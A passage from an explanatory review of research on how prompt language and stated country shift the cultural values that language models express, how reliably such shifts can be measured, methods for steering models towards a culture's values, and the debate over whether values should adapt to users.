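The age of the models explains some of the difference between studies. The largest shifts came from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, and UniVaR's own models date from the same period. Size is a less convincing explanation, because *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes two earlier studies of the Political Compass in which smaller models were more stable across languages. It also describes a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from websites that help voters choose a party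 and found almost no differences between five Western European languages, so the choice of questions and languages evidently matters too.

Some apparent effects of language may be noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten survey questions behind one version of the Inglehart-Welzel map, repeating each question with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), the variation from sampling and wording was larger than the spread between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The 42% is probably a little high, because the study adds the two kinds of variation together, which overstates the total if they are independent.

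Nguyen and Ahmad worked only in English, so they did not test the effect of language, but they found that small changes in wording mattered. When they replaced "the role of God" with the survey's original "how important is God", the typical ratio of noise to differences between models fell from 1.45 to 0.95 for that question. Translating a question also rewords it, so a study that uses one wording per language can mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

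The larger shifts on the Political Compass are unlikely to be noise of this kind. Those that did not depend on a handful of statements were more than twice as large as their variation between runs, and most of them also appeared with a second translation. UniVaR is also partly protected from this noise because its training data include five wordings of every question, although the same translator produced all the non-English versions.

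## What does the finding mean for aligning models with many cultures?

UniVaR is meant to show developers which values a model expresses, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues also used it to track an attempt to change those values. They trained Phi-2, the small model trained on English, with direct preference optimisation, and its position on the map moved from the English answers towards the Chinese ones. This method uses pairs of answers to the same question, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

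The preferred answers were ones that the models ChatGLM and SeaLLM had given in Chinese. In the first 1,000 of the 3,000 steps, Phi-2's distance from the English answers rose only from 3.50 to 3.79. By the end, Phi-2 had clearly moved away from the English answers, but its distance from the Chinese answers was 5.00, still greater than the 3.50 that had separated it from the English ones at the start.

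The embedding can therefore track a change in training, which would help a developer check whether an update has shifted a model's answers. The experiment doesn't show that Phi-2 adopted the values of Chinese people, because the target answers came from two models, ChatGLM and SeaLLM, rather than from Chinese people. Both models were also among the eight used to train UniVaR, so the encoder had already learned to separate their Chinese answers from their English ones. The test would have been stronger with target answers from models the encoder had never seen.

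Preference training also rewards every difference between the two answers, whether or not it concerns values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined why people preferred one chatbot response to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. In Phi-2's training, the preferred answer was chosen only by its original language, which may explain why the model's style changed as well.

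### Prompt language and country labels

Training a model on Chinese-language answers brings it closer to Chinese culture only if language is a good stand-in for culture. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied the prompt language and the user's country separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts stated the user's country, as in "I am from India". Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

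The baseline, English prompts without a label, scored 4.23 on average. The table compares the other three conditions, averaged over the three models, with this baseline for six of the nine countries.

| Country | Local language, no label | Local language, label | English, label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
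| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| All nine | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Naming the country in an English prompt lowered the average score by about half a point, and using the local language alone lowered it by 0.3. India was an exception, since Hindi alone had nearly as much effect as naming the country. Once the prompt named the country, changing the language made almost no difference on average.

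Jeripity Venkata describes the label effects as large in all three models. They range from 0.55 standard deviations for Claude to 1.21 for Gemini, although Claude's confidence interval includes zero. The raters knew the user's country, so they may have seen collectivism where they expected it. Nigeria provides a check on this bias because its "local language" in the study is English. Without a label, the Nigerian prompts were identical to the baseline, and the advice scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline, so the raters' expectations seem to have mattered little in this case. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by about 0.4.

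The average effect of language was small, but it differed between models. With the label held fixed, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but this shift was not statistically significant. These are small shifts on only ten dilemmas, so the evidence for each is weak. But if language were a reliable signal of culture, the models' advice should at least shift in the same direction.

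In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that telling models to reflect China brought them closer to Chinese survey scores than prompting them in Chinese did, but the same was not true for the United States. They gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and compared the results with both countries' national scores. Switching from English to Chinese brought the models 15.2% closer to China's scores, and an English instruction to reflect China brought them 29.8% closer, but doing both brought them only 21.5% closer. Switching from Chinese to English brought the models 24.6% closer to the American scores, while adding an instruction to reflect the United States to the Chinese prompts brought them only 1.5% closer. In English, most of the models were already close to the American scores, and the same instruction moved the models 4.2% further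 away.

Individual models differed a good deal here too. GPT-4.1 came close to China's scores when prompted in Chinese, but DeepSeek's two models scored closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and instruction, even though a Chinese company developed them. Luther and Brown had reworded the survey to ask what the average person feels, so the results may partly reflect which people a model treats as average.

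Many countries also share a language. A model cannot tell Nigerians from Americans when they write in English without naming their country, even though the two groups answer the World Values Survey very differently. UniVaR similarly cannot distinguish Mexico from Spain, because it gives all of a model's Spanish answers the same label.

People keep their culture when they write in a second language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They put multiple-choice questions about everyday culture to three open models in eight languages. The consistency of each model's answers across languages was between 0.31 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Telling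 the models to answer as a person of a given nationality raised this by less than 0.04 on average, so naming a nationality did little to override the effect of the language in these smaller models.

### Giving a model a culture's values

Developers can also try to set a model's values directly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it is answering but leaves its parameters alone. They prepared dilemmas whose two options represent opposite ends of an axis on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two options gives a direction $v$, and steering adds a multiple of it to the state $h$ at four of the model's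 layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

On the axis from traditional to secular values, a positive $\alpha$ makes the model more secular and a negative one more traditional. But steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. In three small open models, the unintended shift was 0.72 to 0.81 times as large as the intended one. Some of this coupling is realistic, because the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 across countries. It is still a problem for cultures that don't follow the general trend, such as Russia's, which is fairly secular but puts little emphasis on self-expression. Adding a description of the target country to the prompt reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama, but it stayed above 0.7 for Qwen and Gemma.

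Xu and colleagues used a similar method to steer models towards Chinese social values, and found that directions derived in one language also worked in others. This is some evidence against UniVaR's assumption that a model has separate values in each language.

Another approach is to train models on people's survey answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained versions of three open models on World Values Survey data from ten cultures, one version per culture. They then tested how well every version could recognise offensive texts from each culture. If the training had captured cultural differences, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts. The researchers measured this as

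$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cultures and $M_{ji}$ is the score of culture $j$'s version on texts from culture $i$. $D$ is 1 when every culture's own version does best. It was 0.92 for Qwen, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.76 for Llama, which means that Llama's own-culture versions scored on average only 76% as high as the best version.

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone can make cultures more alike. Llama's score may also be low because training taught it to follow the answer format, which reduced invalid answers from 21% to 11%. A version trained on the wrong culture might have scored higher simply because it followed instructions better. Adding short scenarios about social norms raised $D$ for all three models, to 0.89 for Llama. Also adding Wikipedia articles lowered Llama's $D$ to 0.76 and left the other two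 models below their survey-only scores, so more text about a culture doesn't necessarily help.

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) proposes training on conversations in which models play people in social situations. But simulated people may be a poor substitute for real ones. Yao and colleagues compared simulations with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The simulations varied less than the participants and generally resembled adults under 45 more than older people.

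### Should values depend on the user's culture?

These methods assume that a model should reflect a particular culture, which researchers dispute. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models biased towards some cultures' values can cause misunderstandings and social tension, and that cultural alignment supports global pluralism. Negru and colleagues warn that models may impose supposedly universal beliefs on their users. The models they tested kept much the same values in English and Chinese, which they saw as a failure to adapt.

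Jeripity Venkata shares this concern after finding that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The size of that gap is doubtful because several countries' survey averages lie exactly at one end of the scale, which would mean every respondent gave the most extreme answer.

Other researchers put consistency first. Resck and colleagues consider it a failure to follow instructions when a model is told who the user is but its answer still changes with the language. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, argue that nobody should get worse advice because of the language they use. They asked five open models 20 everyday questions that mentioned no culture. Even when the answers were translated into English, another model could usually match them to the culture of their original language. Answers in Hindi, Swahili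 and Hebrew were also worse than those in English. Bias against Hindi in the judging probably doesn't fully explain the lower Hindi scores, since English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

Adapting to a culture also risks stereotyping. In Jeripity Venkata's study, "I am from Japan" made advice more collectivist, although Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the chosen survey questions. Even accurate averages can mislead, because people within a country disagree. Yao and colleagues found that the average difference in values between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, close to the 0.354 between cultures. Their participants' own values also differed from the values they attributed to their community, and the simulations mostly came closer to the attributed values. A model that adapts to "Japanese values" may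 therefore reflect the values that people expect Japanese people to have.

The two sides disagree more about culture than about language. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the prompt language is often desirable for questions about local matters. Supporters of adaptation want answers to suit the user's culture, which doesn't change when a British person writes in Spanish. Neither position justifies changing the advice given to a known user merely because the user switched languages.

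It is harder to decide what a model should do once it knows the user's culture. One of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas comes from someone who has had severe anxiety for almost a year. A doctor has recommended therapy, but the family says it would bring shame. The study compares the advice with how important religion is in the user's country, so encouraging a Nigerian user to see a therapist can count as a failure of cultural alignment. But this user says they need help, and the family's view is the obstacle. A model can consider how the family is likely to react, and suggest ways to deal with it, without recommending what the average person in the country would prefer.

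Consistency has a similar difficulty, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. Resck and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train each model towards the answer it gave in the most languages, which raised agreement between languages by 0.07 to 0.10. They point out that a model is still consistent if it gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language, so they separately measured whether answers fitted the user's stated nationality.

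Whichever aim developers choose, they can't learn how a model behaves in other languages by auditing its values only in English. An English audit of GPT-4.1 would not have revealed how close its answers came to China's when Luther and Brown prompted it in Chinese. Developers also can't apply a standard correction to English results, because the effect of language differs between models and even between languages, as the Hindi results show. They need to ask the same questions in every language they plan to support, with and without a country label, to tell whether a model is responding to the language or to the user's stated country.
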